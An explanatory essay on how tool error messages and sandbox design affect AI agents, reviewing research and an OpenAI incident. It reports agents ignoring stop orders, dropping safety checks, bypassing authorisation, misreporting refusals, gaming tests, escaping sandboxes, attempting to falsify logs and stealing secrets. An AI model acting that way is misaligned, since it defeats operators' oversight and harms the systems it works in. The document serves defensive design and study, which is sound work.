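An agent that gets an error usually has to decide within seconds what to do next, while a person on a website can wait for an engineer to fix it. People who write guidance for agent tools therefore want agents to see more detail about errors. The most detailed guidance comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), dates from July 28, 2026. It separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Tool execution errors should contain "actionable feedback that language models can use to self-correct", and the software that connects the model to the tool should pass them on to the model.

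The November 25, 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol already had this wording. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that is now part of the standard, explains that if a model can read why a tool rejected its input, it can correct the input without human help and complete more tasks. Anthropic published its own guide, *Writing effective tools for agents*, on September 11, 2025. A summary of the guide on joshuaberkowitz.us, *Unlocking agentic potential best practices for building AI tools from Anthropic*, lists actionable error messages among the ways to avoid wasting resources.

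Many helpful errors reveal nothing about the system behind the tool. In one of the specification's examples, an agent asks for a departure date in the past, and the error message includes today's date and the requirement that the departure date be in the future. The mistake was in the agent's input, so the agent can correct it without knowing how the system works.

The conflict arises when the correction depends on hidden information. *Errors*, a Model Context Protocol guide for TypeScript developers, includes a sample tool that reads notes. If a model calls it with the name of a note that doesn't exist, the error lists the names of all existing notes so the model can pick one. That list is harmless if the notes are recipes, but if a company names its notes after the firms it secretly plans to buy, one wrong guess reveals all of those firms.

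Developers can also disclose details by accident. In the same software kit, if a tool crashes, the model receives the text of the crash report as the error. A database library might include the name of the server that refused the connection in that text. The MCP specification requires developers to sanitise what their tools return, so they should remove the name themselves, because the automatic conversion doesn't.

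### Three ways to report a blocked call

Suppose a rule stops an agent from uploading a large file. The tool could explain the rule, report only that the call failed, or state that the agent may not do this:

| Design | Example | What it leaks | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed reason | "Uploads above 10 MB need approval" | The rule and its exact limit | Ask for approval, or split the file to stay below the limit |
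| Generic failure | "The call failed" | Only that the call failed, provided all failures look alike | Retry, try another tool, look for a fault, or give up |
| Explicit prohibition | "You may not upload this file" | That a rule exists and covers this file | Stop and report the block, or look for a way around it |

A detailed reason is best for an honest agent that can comply with the rule, but it also lets an agent satisfy the rule's wording while defeating its purpose, for example by splitting the file. In *KAIJU*, Guerin and Guerin (2026) object to detailed rejections because an agent that reads why the system blocked a call can rephrase the command, switch tools or test where the limit lies. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who adapted to what they observed defeated all 12 defenses tested. The study is good evidence about deliberate attackers, but an agent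 troubleshooting an ordinary task may respond differently.

### A blocked call that looks like a fault

KAIJU, the system that Guerin and Guerin built, uses generic failures, which tell the model that a step failed but not why. The model plans a series of tool calls, and separate software runs them. Before each call, a gate checks whether the tool is on the permitted list and whether its impact is within the task's limit. Reading has impact 0, writing 1 and deleting 2, so a request to delete a file fails if the limit is 1. An outside service can also refuse access to a particular resource. The service may give a reason, such as a drone's destination lying outside its authorised airspace, but the model doesn't receive it.

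Guerin and Guerin argue that this leaks nothing about the gate's criteria and leaves the model no way to probe them. That claim is too strong. The model can still tell success from failure, so each attempt can give it up to one bit of information about the criteria. If reading and writing succeed but every deletion fails, a capable model could guess that the gate blocks deletions.

The generic message may also reveal that a call was blocked. When a step fails, KAIJU asks a model to read the error and plan a replacement. A missing file would normally produce a specific error, such as "file not found". If only blocked calls produce a bare "failed", that message shows that the call was blocked. The padding oracles had the same weakness. An operator could avoid it by making every error equally vague, but then the errors wouldn't help the agent with ordinary faults either.

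KAIJU is also built to persist. The replacement plan can change the request, use another tool or skip the step, and the system can't stop halfway to ask the user. In one comparison, an ordinary agent stopped to ask for permission to install a missing astronomy library, while KAIJU tried other approaches and finished the calculation in 31.7 seconds. This persistence is useful when a library is missing, but if a rule blocked the call, it leads KAIJU to repeatedly attempt something the operator has forbidden. The user also can't learn from the final report that the obstacle was a rule.

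The gate also checks each of these attempts, so the design doesn't depend on the agent giving up. Guerin and Guerin tested KAIJU's speed and accuracy, including on 40 queries of varying difficulty, but did not measure whether generic errors reduced probing.

Other developers have made the opposite choice. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), from IQuest Research, describes training environments that stop an agent from fetching existing solutions or hidden test material. The agent is told explicitly that the operation is blocked, so that it can continue without that access. The developers also exclude failures caused by the environment from the training signal, which reduces the risk, described earlier, that broken tools will teach a model to explore. To do this, they need records that show whether the environment or the agent caused each failure. They don't report how often agents probed after explicit feedback,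 or compare its effect with that of a vaguer message.

### Do agents obey a "keep out" notice?

An explicit prohibition is useful only if agents respect it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether they do with the "Recuse Signal", a standard notice that a server can show to automated visitors. Agents had to log in to a server and report its free disk space. The login worked and the task was harmless, but the server displayed an unenforced notice asking AI agents to disconnect and tell their operators.

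| Model | Trials in which the agent withdrew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of the 3 in which it registered the notice |

Without a notice, the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 trials, so the notice caused the withdrawals. The differences between models are estimated less precisely. Gemini had only 20 trials, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. Llama usually produced garbled output and never connected, which suggests confusion more than defiance. All five models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

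The agents responded to the content of the notice, not just its presence. None withdrew in 176 trials with milder notices, which contained requests to slow down or be careful. However, the agents sent no fewer commands after a request to slow down, and in 100 trials none passed an advisory warning on to the user. Vague requests for caution therefore seem to be of little use in an error message. An operator who wants the user to know about a block should have the harness inform the user directly.

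An agent's other instructions also affect how it responds to a notice. In a smaller test, Munirathinam told the agents that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and the coding agent Claude Code still withdrew. Either response can be reasonable, since the owner may have given permission or someone could have made the claim up. An agent shouldn't have to resolve this, so the operator should make sure that the agent's instructions agree with its tools' error messages.

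### Asking a running agent to stop

Agents complied less once they had started work. Munirathinam gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a server health check that took several commands and, after the first or second command, told them to stop. The order appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the 40 trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. No agent stopped, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the task.

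The position of the order affected only whether the agents noticed it. None mentioned it when it was in a command's output, and all did when it was in the conversation. They typically finished the job and then reported that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the order was in the output.

An agent may similarly miss a refusal in a tool's output, especially if the output also contains the data it was looking for. Making agents more obedient to such text would expose them to attackers, because prompt injections usually arrive in tool output. If an agent obeyed every order to stop, anyone able to write on a page it reads could halt it. Developers wouldn't have to choose between these risks if the harness reported the refusal as an error, in a form that web pages and files can't imitate.

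Munirathinam also tested having the harness, rather than the agent, act on the order. The harness searched each tool result for the standard line and ended the agent's run when it found it. It did so in all 120 trials with six models, and it stopped none of the 60 runs without an order. When the harness left the decision to the agents, they stopped in only 28 of 120 trials (23%), and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's.

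The perfect score shows that the interceptor worked, which is unsurprising because it stops the loop whatever the model would have done. The 23% shows how much the interceptor was needed. It can't stop a program that the agent has already started outside the loop. It also relies on text in tool results, so an operator would have to prevent outsiders from using such text to halt agents.

### When a safety check fails

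A blocked action and a broken safety check call for different responses. If a virus scanner crashes, the agent may look for another scanner, but it shouldn't skip the scan. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep such protections when the tools that provide them fail. In an upload task, for example, the agent had to scan a document for sensitive information and confirm its authorisation before sending the file. Other tasks required a backup before a change, or an access check before a database query.

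The researchers ran seven models on 12 kinds of task, for a total of 756 runs. When faults targeted the protective tools, agents dropped a protection after the fault in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 (3.6%) when faults were random. Part of the gap arose because agents encountered the two kinds of fault at different rates. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

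Agents also skipped a protection in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%) in which every tool worked, so faults were not the only cause. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it often acted without one from the start, as it did in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 of its runs.

A further experiment comes closest to testing how the wording of an error changes what agents do. Four models received one of three reports when a protective tool failed:

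| Reported status | Runs in which the agent then dropped the protection |
|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 43 of 143 (30%) |
| Incomplete | 44 of 143 (31%) |
| Unknown | 48 of 142 (34%) |

The difference between the clearest and the vaguest report is just under four percentage points. If the runs are independent, the uncertainty is about 11 points either way, so a moderate effect is still possible. The experiment suggests that telling an agent clearly that a check has failed is not enough to make it stop. In 68 runs, agents went ahead after a tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

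DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the tool could fail once, in 16 when it could fail twice, and in 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. An error that encourages pointless retries may therefore waste time and also make some models more likely to drop protections.

### Enforcing the rule and explaining the way forward

Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, which checks before an upload that the required scan and authorisation exist, rather than relying on the agent's plan. Both must still apply to this version of the file and this destination, so a scan no longer counts if the agent has edited the file since. ARGUS blocks the upload if these conditions aren't met, but the agent may meet them with any scanner or order of steps.

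The researchers compared three set-ups in 864 runs with four models. One had no enforcement, one blocked unprotected actions with a generic message, and one blocked them and explained how to recover. The 288 runs without enforcement had 97 losses of protection, and the 576 runs with it had none. Software that checks every sensitive action should prevent all such losses, so this result mainly confirms that it worked on these tasks.

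The comparison between generic error messages and guidance is more useful here, because both set-ups enforced the same conditions and gave the agent the same recovery tools. After a fault, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks (26%) with the generic message and 21 of 33 (64%) with guidance, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to all 35. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the guidance.

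So the helpful errors improved the agents' work without weakening protection. But ARGUS counted only the unprotected actions that took effect, not the attempts it blocked. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether agents with generic errors probed more, or how much the guidance revealed. The guidance covered conditions an honest agent needed to know, such as a missing scan, and not the addresses or names of hidden machines.

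A reason can also go out of date. In a scripted test without a model, the researchers changed or withdrew authorisation after ARGUS had approved a plan. The original version of ARGUS allowed all 112 operations that relied on the old permission, while a version that rechecked authorisation at each action rejected them all. If an error tells an agent how to obtain permission, the system should not treat that error as permission.

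### Reporting a block or working around it

An agent may keep trying to access a website even when the site explicitly refuses it. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on web tasks where a barrier blocked the page they needed, such as a dead link, a login page, a paywall or a request limit. Some tasks had a legitimate alternative, such as an archived copy, but in others the only correct response was to report the barrier or ask the user for help.

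The models succeeded in 89.4% of tasks without a barrier and 43.7% with one. When no legitimate source existed, they honestly reported this and correctly identified the barrier 58.0% of the time on average. They broke an access rule in 11.0% of runs on simulated sites and 17.7% on recorded copies of real ones, for instance by disguising their identity or ignoring a site's rules for automated visitors.

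Models that found more alternatives did not always report problems more honestly. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a legitimate alternative in only 27.6% of the simulated tasks that had one, but reported honestly in 88.0% of those that had none. MiniMax 3.1 Flash found alternatives more often (42.7%), but reported honestly in only 19.1% of cases and broke a rule in 28.7% of runs. Most models also took more steps on impossible tasks than on tasks with an alternative. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged over 37 steps on impossible tasks, while models typically needed three to five when there was no barrier.

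The agents normally had to recognise the sites' rules for themselves. When Liu and colleagues stated the rules in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's instructions and added a checklist for its final report, its honest reporting rose from 68.4% to 82.7% and its violations fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Most of the violations remained, which is another reason not to rely on wording alone.

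Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on a similar choice, using 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, so it can't score well by always refusing. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

In one category, a tool that the task depended on failed. GPT-5.5 got 76.1% of those pairs right, and DeepSeek V3.2 got only 25.1%. Counting only the pairs where the model could do the ordinary task, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 held back every time after the failure, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so 31.0% of the time. Some models can respond well to a broken tool, but an operator can't assume that any particular model will.

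In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool result, so missing information does not explain most of the mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, used another tool to get around a required check. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a check was missing and then transferred $500 without authorisation in a simulation. A clearer error would not have helped models that had already recognised the problem.

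In 17.8% of the runs where they should have refused, agents took no harmful action but neither properly refused nor asked the user a question. In another 2.6%, they took the harmful action and then claimed to have held back. An operator therefore can't rely on the agent's own account of a block, and needs a record from the tool or the harness.

### Do vague errors cause more probing?

A vague error reveals less than a detailed one at first, but the agent may still learn more overall, depending on what it does next. Suppose an agent can install software from only one of eight internal sources. An error that names the one that works gives the agent three bits of information and ends the search. After a bare "failed", the agent might try all the others and could discover machines, other users' files or a shared login. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI found that its agents probed more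 when expected tools were missing or faulty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosing a rule does the operator 1 unit of harm and a search by the agent does 100. If 6% of agents search after a generic error and 4% after an explicit prohibition, the expected harm is 6 units for the generic error and 1 + 4 = 5 for the prohibition. If 5% search in both cases, the generic error does less harm, at 5 units against 6. With these numbers, an explicit prohibition is worthwhile if it reduces the share of agents that search by more than one percentage point.

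Nobody seems to have measured that reduction. The experiment on reported statuses varied how certain the failure was, but never told agents that the action was forbidden. ARGUS compared generic and helpful feedback but did not count probes. The Recuse tests used notices that agents could ignore without consequence, whereas a blocked agent has to find another route to continue. Davidovich and colleagues observed agents building workarounds after ordinary system errors, but had no comparison group that received an explicit explanation.

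A direct test would give agents the same task and the same block, and randomly assign them to receive a detailed reason, a generic failure or a prohibition. Researchers would count probes per hour and ask the agents at the end what they had inferred about the system. They would need about 435 independent runs for each of the two messages compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% in the share of agents that probe. Several of the experiments above were larger than that in total, so the test is feasible.

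Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that vague errors make each reply leak less, and plausible but unproven that they increase probing. The answer probably differs between models, as nearly every other result here does. An intruder who has taken control of an agent is a separate case, because the intruder learns from an explicit prohibition but doesn't feel bound to obey it.

### A short reason for the agent and details for the log

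An operator can give the agent and the engineers different messages. SI-11 already allows this by limiting who may see errors, and websites do it by showing users a reference number and keeping the details in private logs. The Model Context Protocol guide to errors also recommends choosing by audience, but the audiences it considers are the model and the application around it, and it doesn't cover keeping details for the operator.

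Agents need to know which response is appropriate, and there are far fewer responses than causes of failure. A system could therefore group failures by what the agent should do next:

| Reason given to the agent | What the agent should do | What only the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid request, with the faulty argument named | Correct it and try again | The full error from the program |
| Temporary fault, with a waiting time | Wait, then retry once | The machine that failed and why |
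| Not available for this task | Use an approved alternative if the message names one, otherwise report it | Whether the item is forbidden or doesn't exist, and the rule involved |
| Stop | Make no more calls | Who or what ordered the stop |

A choice of four reasons reveals at most two bits per call, apart from the added details, no matter how many different faults can occur. The third reason is explicit enough about permission that the agent knows not to look for another route, but an outsider who reads the message can't tell a protected file from a missing one. In a similar case from the Model Context Protocol specification, an agent uses a reference to a shopping basket that has expired or never existed. The agent needs a new basket either way, so one message can cover both faults.

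The reasons should also be stable, meaning that the same situation always produces the same wording. If the text varied with the hidden cause, an agent could learn to tell the causes apart, as attackers did with TLS alerts. Reference numbers should be random, because sequential numbers would reveal how many errors other users had caused between two of the agent's own. The harness can also act on stable reasons itself, for example by refusing a tenth identical retry or ending the run when it receives "stop".

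A stable reason can still be wrong. KAIJU safely denies access if its outside approval service doesn't answer, but it would be false to tell the agent that the resource is forbidden. The harness should keep blocking the action but report a temporary fault. Otherwise the agent may abandon permitted work, and the user may never learn that a restart would have fixed the problem.

The agent must not be able to read the log, because the log holds the machine names and rules that the short message leaves out. It may also contain passwords that someone typed into the wrong box. An engineer who pastes a log entry into the conversation to help a stuck agent gives the agent all of this.

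## What protects a system whose layout an agent has worked out?

Once an agent has worked out a system's layout, the system is only as safe as it would be if the operator had published the layout. Security engineers plan for this case. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure against an enemy who knows exactly how it works but doesn't have the key.

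One reason for the principle is that keys are easy to replace. An operator who suspects someone has copied a password can change it within minutes, but moving every server and rewriting every network rule may take weeks. Another reason is that outsiders can't check a design they can't see. The programmer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust it.

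An operator who applies the principle to a sandbox assumes the agent has a complete map of it, including addresses, software versions and rules, and then asks what the agent could do with that map. Only a few keys and passwords have to stay secret, and the agent shouldn't have those.

### What hiding the layout still buys

Secrecy slows a search, and rate limits slow it further. Suppose a service listens on one of 65,535 ports. An agent that doesn't know which one needs about 33,000 calls on average to find it, instead of one. At 100 calls per second, the search takes only five and a half minutes. If the operator allows one call per second, it takes about nine hours.

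The search also leaves a record of tens of thousands of failed calls, which is probably more useful to the operator than the delay. But the record helps only if someone notices the failures and acts before the search ends.

Secrecy about a layout is also easy to lose for good. In the OpenAI incident, agents that found a route described it on the message board, so hundreds of others could use it without searching. Rebuilding the service didn't restore the secrecy. OpenAI notes that agents set up a second message board on July 8, after the rebuild, and that their model had been in training while the first board and its unintended internet access existed. OpenAI doesn't claim that the model remembered the route, but training can reinforce a habit of looking in a particular place, and changing a password doesn't remove that habit.

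### Protections that work against an agent with a map

Each of the usual protections addresses a particular failure, and each leaves the agent something it can still do:

| Protection | Failure it addresses | What a well-informed agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A tool meant for one job also permits others | Misuse the access its own task needs |
| Credentials outside the sandbox, different for each run | An agent copies a login, shares it or keeps it for later | Send bad requests to services it may use |
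| Harness separate from the sandbox | Code in the sandbox alters approvals or logs | Return misleading results to the harness |
| No services shared between runs | One agent's discovery reaches the others | Explore its own sandbox alone |
| Controlled egress | Code in the sandbox contacts outside machines | Use approved sites, or attack the proxy |
| Refusal by default | A broken check lets everything through | Interrupt its own work by overloading the check |

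Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires. The login that OpenAI's agents shared for downloading packages also let them write to the package service. Read-only access would have prevented the first message board, though agents could still have learned about one another from the packages in the cache.

An agent's permissions need to limit what it can do within a service, as well as which services it can reach. The industry coalition CoSAI describes an agent at a gym whose permissions specified which booking function it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. The coalition recommends tying every action to the person it is for, the resource involved and the conditions that apply. If an agent delegates work, the authority it passes on should narrow at each step.

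Keeping passwords out of an agent's sandbox prevents the agent from leaking them. Willison describes a commercial sandbox from the software company Deno that contains a meaningless placeholder where the password would normally be. When the agent's code sends a request to an approved service, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real password. An agent that understands this arrangement can still read only the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. The agent can still ask the approved service to do something harmful, because the proxy adds the password whatever the request is for.

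Each run should also have its own credentials, which expire when the run ends. If agents share one login, the operator can't tell from a log which agent made a request, or lock out one agent without locking out all of them. Credentials that still work after a run ends can also be used by later agents. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package cache and used it to regain administrator access.

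OpenAI's guide for developers recommends that the runtime supply credentials directly, so that they never appear in prompts, task files or anything the agent produces. It also recommends giving the sandbox only the files the agent needs. The harness, with its approvals and logs, runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's incident report gives some evidence that this separation works. Agents sometimes tried to falsify the record of their actions, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

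Records from outside the sandbox are also better evidence of what an agent did than its transcript. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether an agent had exploited a weakness in a test or only had the opportunity to. Their system, which used records from the test's infrastructure, was right 96% of the time, while a detector that read only the transcripts was right 36% of the time. Two agents can get the same score on the same weak test, one honestly and one by copying leaked answers, so an operator who punishes every run on a weak test will often punish an honest agent.

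### The permitted route out

Shared services were the main weakness in the OpenAI incident. On July 9 an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. It then reached the internet through the package service, which the controls allowed it to use. A list of approved destinations therefore has to account for everything those destinations can reach.

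The simplest remedy is to give each run its own copy of whatever it needs. If the operator knows in advance which packages a task requires, the runs can instead share a fixed, read-only collection. An agent that needs an unexpected package then has to stop and ask for it, but that inconvenience seems acceptable for high-risk work.

Several layers of protection help only if they don't fail together. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past the sandbox and a 1% chance of getting past the network controls. If the two are independent, it gets past both once in 10,000 attempts. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that a single flaw in a shared service opens both, the risk is about one in 200, some 50 times higher. OpenAI now controls network access at two separate levels, around each sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines. It also prevents workloads from changing their own network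 boundaries.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey designs of this kind in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and conclude that agents are safer when the system's structure enforces a boundary than when it is only stated in a prompt. They also apply this to boundaries between agents, which the message board lacked, and say that an agent should treat a message from another agent as information and not as an order.

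### When a check stops working

Refusal by default, or "failing closed", means an action doesn't go ahead if the check that should approve it is unavailable. Letting requests through instead is especially risky with persistent agents, because an agent that retries often enough can overload the check and disable it without meaning to. In July, OpenAI's agents overloaded the package service and put it out of action.

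Ordinary isolation solves only part of this problem. Zheng and colleagues examined what six standard isolation mechanisms would have prevented in agent tests. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four of their seven categories, but none of the six helped with checks that fail open or graders that accept submissions they should reject. In one theorem-proving task, for example, the agent submitted a file that turned off part of the proof checker, and the isolated grader applied the file's settings and gave full marks.

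One system labels runs with too little evidence "inconclusive", so a missing record doesn't count as proof of good behavior. The system still relies on the operating system and the software that isolates the agent. If an agent takes control of those, the records may be wrong.

When a system fails closed, an outage of the approval service stops all work that needs approval, and engineers under pressure may turn the check off so that work can resume. Operators can reduce that temptation by running a second approval service and by letting agents continue with work that needs no approval.

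### Fixed response times

An agent that knows a system's layout can still learn from response times what is happening inside it, such as whether another customer has recently used a cache or which rule stopped a request. Adding random delays only slows this leak, but a proxy can instead hold every reply until a fixed time after the request arrives.

The cost depends on the slowest requests. Suppose 90% of requests take 0.1 seconds, 9% take 0.5 seconds and 1% take 5 seconds, and an agent makes 200 requests one after another:

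| Policy | Time for each reply | Total waiting time | Outcomes an agent can tell apart by timing or cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed time | 0.1, 0.5 or 5 seconds | 37 seconds | 3 |
| Hold every reply for 5 seconds | 5 seconds | Almost 17 minutes | 1 |
| Hold for 0.5 seconds and cut off slower requests | 0.5 seconds | 100 seconds | 2 |

The last policy adds much less delay than waiting for the slowest request, but on average two of the 200 requests fail. Each of these tool failures reveals that the request was slow, and may prompt an agent to explore. An operator could reserve the long fixed time for the few services whose delays depend on something secret.

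The proxy has to hold errors for as long as it holds successful replies. Even then, a fixed delay doesn't hide other signals, such as a shared processor slowing down.

### Why failed calls are a useful warning

An agent exploring a system has to guess, so it produces many refusals, missing pages and unanswered connections in a short time. Normal use produces fewer of these failures because the agent mostly requests things that exist and that it is allowed to access. By counting the failures, an operator can detect exploration without understanding the agent's reasoning, even if nobody has seen the method of attack before.

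Honest agents also fail often. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, an alarm at the first blocked call would have gone off in a third of the runs under the strictest policy. Raising the alarm only after an unusual burst of blocked calls will produce far fewer false alarms, but they can still outnumber the real ones.

Suppose 20 of 20,000 runs involve serious exploration. An alarm that goes off in 90% of these and in 2% of ordinary runs will flag 18 real cases and about 400 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. If a second signal has the same error rates and is independent of the first, requiring both leaves about 16 real cases and eight false ones. Two-thirds of the alarms are then real, but about two more real cases are missed.

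The variety of the failures is probably a better signal than their number. An agent that tries to download the same file 20 times is probably just retrying, while one that tries once on each of 20 machines is probably searching. Comparing runs also helps, because if hundreds of agents lose contact with the same service at the same moment, the service has most likely broken down. The agents may still have caused the breakdown, as they did in July.

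Decoys can give a much clearer warning. An operator can set up a file, login or machine that no legitimate task needs, and raise an alarm when anyone touches it. OpenAI is adding such tripwires. Secrecy still matters for decoys, since an agent that knows which machines are decoys will avoid them. But their locations are more like a key than part of the design, because the operator can choose new decoys for each run.

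### The alarms OpenAI received

OpenAI had several warnings before it discovered the extent of its agents' activity:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | None, according to Green |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a kind of port scan | Responders traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop |
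| July 4–5 | The package service went down | Engineers found an administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and removed the shared login from new runs |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool reported unusual use of internal accounts | Responders stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alarm on June 27 was real, and the responders read it correctly. OpenAI says that they connected the sweep to agents using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. They had most of the important facts two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and decided to let the run continue. More sensitive monitoring would not have changed that decision. They may have let it continue because ExploitGym tests hacking skills, so hacking in the logs looked like the test working as planned.

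The report also says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the importance of the message board when the service was rebuilt in early July. The repair blocked the particular weaknesses the agents had used. Security tests resumed on July 7, and by just after midnight on July 8 agents had found another way to the internet.

Even on July 19, the response took hours. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own storage services.

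OpenAI has since changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Monitors now read the models' chains of thought as well as their actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The agents read the secrets about two hours and 40 minutes after the July 19 alarm, so this rule would have stopped the runs before then.

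At the false-alarm rates in the example above, such a rule would pause many harmless runs for each dangerous one. That is tolerable if a pause wastes an hour of computing time, but much less so if the agent is running a customer's payment system. OpenAI reserves round-the-clock calls for the most severe alarms, which should keep the number of calls manageable.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company developed the monitors knowing what the agents had done, so they may do less well on something new. The monitors also depend on models writing down their intentions. The agents in this incident were very open about their plans, including plans to deceive the grader, but later models may not be.

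### Repairs after July

OpenAI eventually removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer and give the code inside less contact with the real one. High-risk runs may use at most a controlled cache of web pages, and only if their task needs it. OpenAI is also building a tool that can stop every run of a given test or type of agent at once. It regularly uses its own models to attack its defenses, because a routine network change can reopen a gap that engineers had closed.

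A virtual machine offers only partial protection. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a security researcher who concluded from tests with a version of GPT-5.6 that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking.

In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products could cut the compromise of out-of-scope infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The report attributes this to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to Codex, the coding product, in another. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Knowing this would be useful because instructions are very easy to add.

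Making each agent a hundred times less likely to break into something it shouldn't may still not be enough when many agents run at once. If 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of doing so, about 200 will succeed. Reducing the chance to 0.01% leaves two on average, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An agent that succeeds can pass on what it has found to all the others if they share a service; otherwise, the damage is more likely to stay within one run. Better behavior and better isolation therefore make each other more effective.

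OpenAI also offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In early tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. Such reviewers can also allow harmful actions and block useful ones. Willison reports that a comparable feature in Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes let a malicious program start and then blocked the agent's attempt to shut it down. He prefers to assume that an agent's commands could do anything the sandbox allows, and to make the sandbox strict.

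### Repairing the tasks that reward workarounds

Developers can also reduce the number of agents that look for workarounds. Fixing broken tasks is a good place to start, since they can reward exploration and nothing else. OpenAI found one case where an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own version with a hidden original. The agent found a weakness that let it read the original, copied it and received a reward.

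Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Arctic-SWE* that public training data can contain many faulty tasks. They checked 21,099 programming tasks, in which an agent has to fix a described problem and a set of tests decides whether it succeeded. In 15.3% of them, the tests didn't run or didn't agree with the official solution. After this standard check, they had a model write plausible but wrong solutions to the remaining 17,861 tasks. In 5,351 of these (30%), a wrong solution earned full marks.

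Another 1,233 tasks had the opposite fault, because their tests required something the description never mentioned. An agent can't solve such a task from the description alone, so it has a reason to look for the tests. The researchers repaired these tasks by rewriting the descriptions. They kept 7,500 tasks at first and later recovered others by strengthening weak tests.

Stricter tests lowered the models' scores on the training tasks but improved their results on new ones, so a developer who watched only the training score would have wrongly concluded that the tests had hurt the models. After training on the repaired data, a small model's success rate on a standard set of programming problems rose from 47.4% to 65.0%, compared with 62.0% after training on an older, unchanged set of tasks. The two runs used different collections of tasks, so the three-point difference may not be due entirely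 to the repairs, but the researchers' controlled comparisons also favored the repaired data.

Liu and colleagues also studied failures that the harness fixes. If a model writes a badly formed tool call, many harnesses return a hint and let it continue. If the model then succeeds, training rewards the whole attempt, including the faulty call. The researchers instead ended the attempt with no reward after a badly formed call. In a test on 160 tasks, the original training method collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks, while training with the stricter rule lasted until the 42nd. The software had also been silently correcting some mistakes, so the researchers added a check of the model's raw output. With both changes, training didn't collapse.

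The experiment measured coding success, not probing, but training can reinforce workarounds in the same way. Ending the attempt is too harsh a response to a fault in the environment, since the agent did nothing wrong. A developer can instead exclude such attempts from training or reward an honest report. In the earlier example of 16 attempts at a task with a broken tool, 15 agents report the fault and one finds a way around it. If a report scores 1 and the workaround 0, the average is 15/16. Each report gets a small positive credit and the workaround gets about −0.94, the reverse of what happened before. But the developer has to know that the tool is broken, because if agents could also earn a reward by reporting faults in working tools, they would learn to give up on hard tasks.

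Penalising workarounds may teach agents to use the ones a monitor misses. If the monitor detects only some workarounds, training discourages those and leaves the others rewarded. Developers can avoid this problem where they are able to repair the task, because an agent with a working tool has less to gain from a workaround.

### Is a better sandbox enough?

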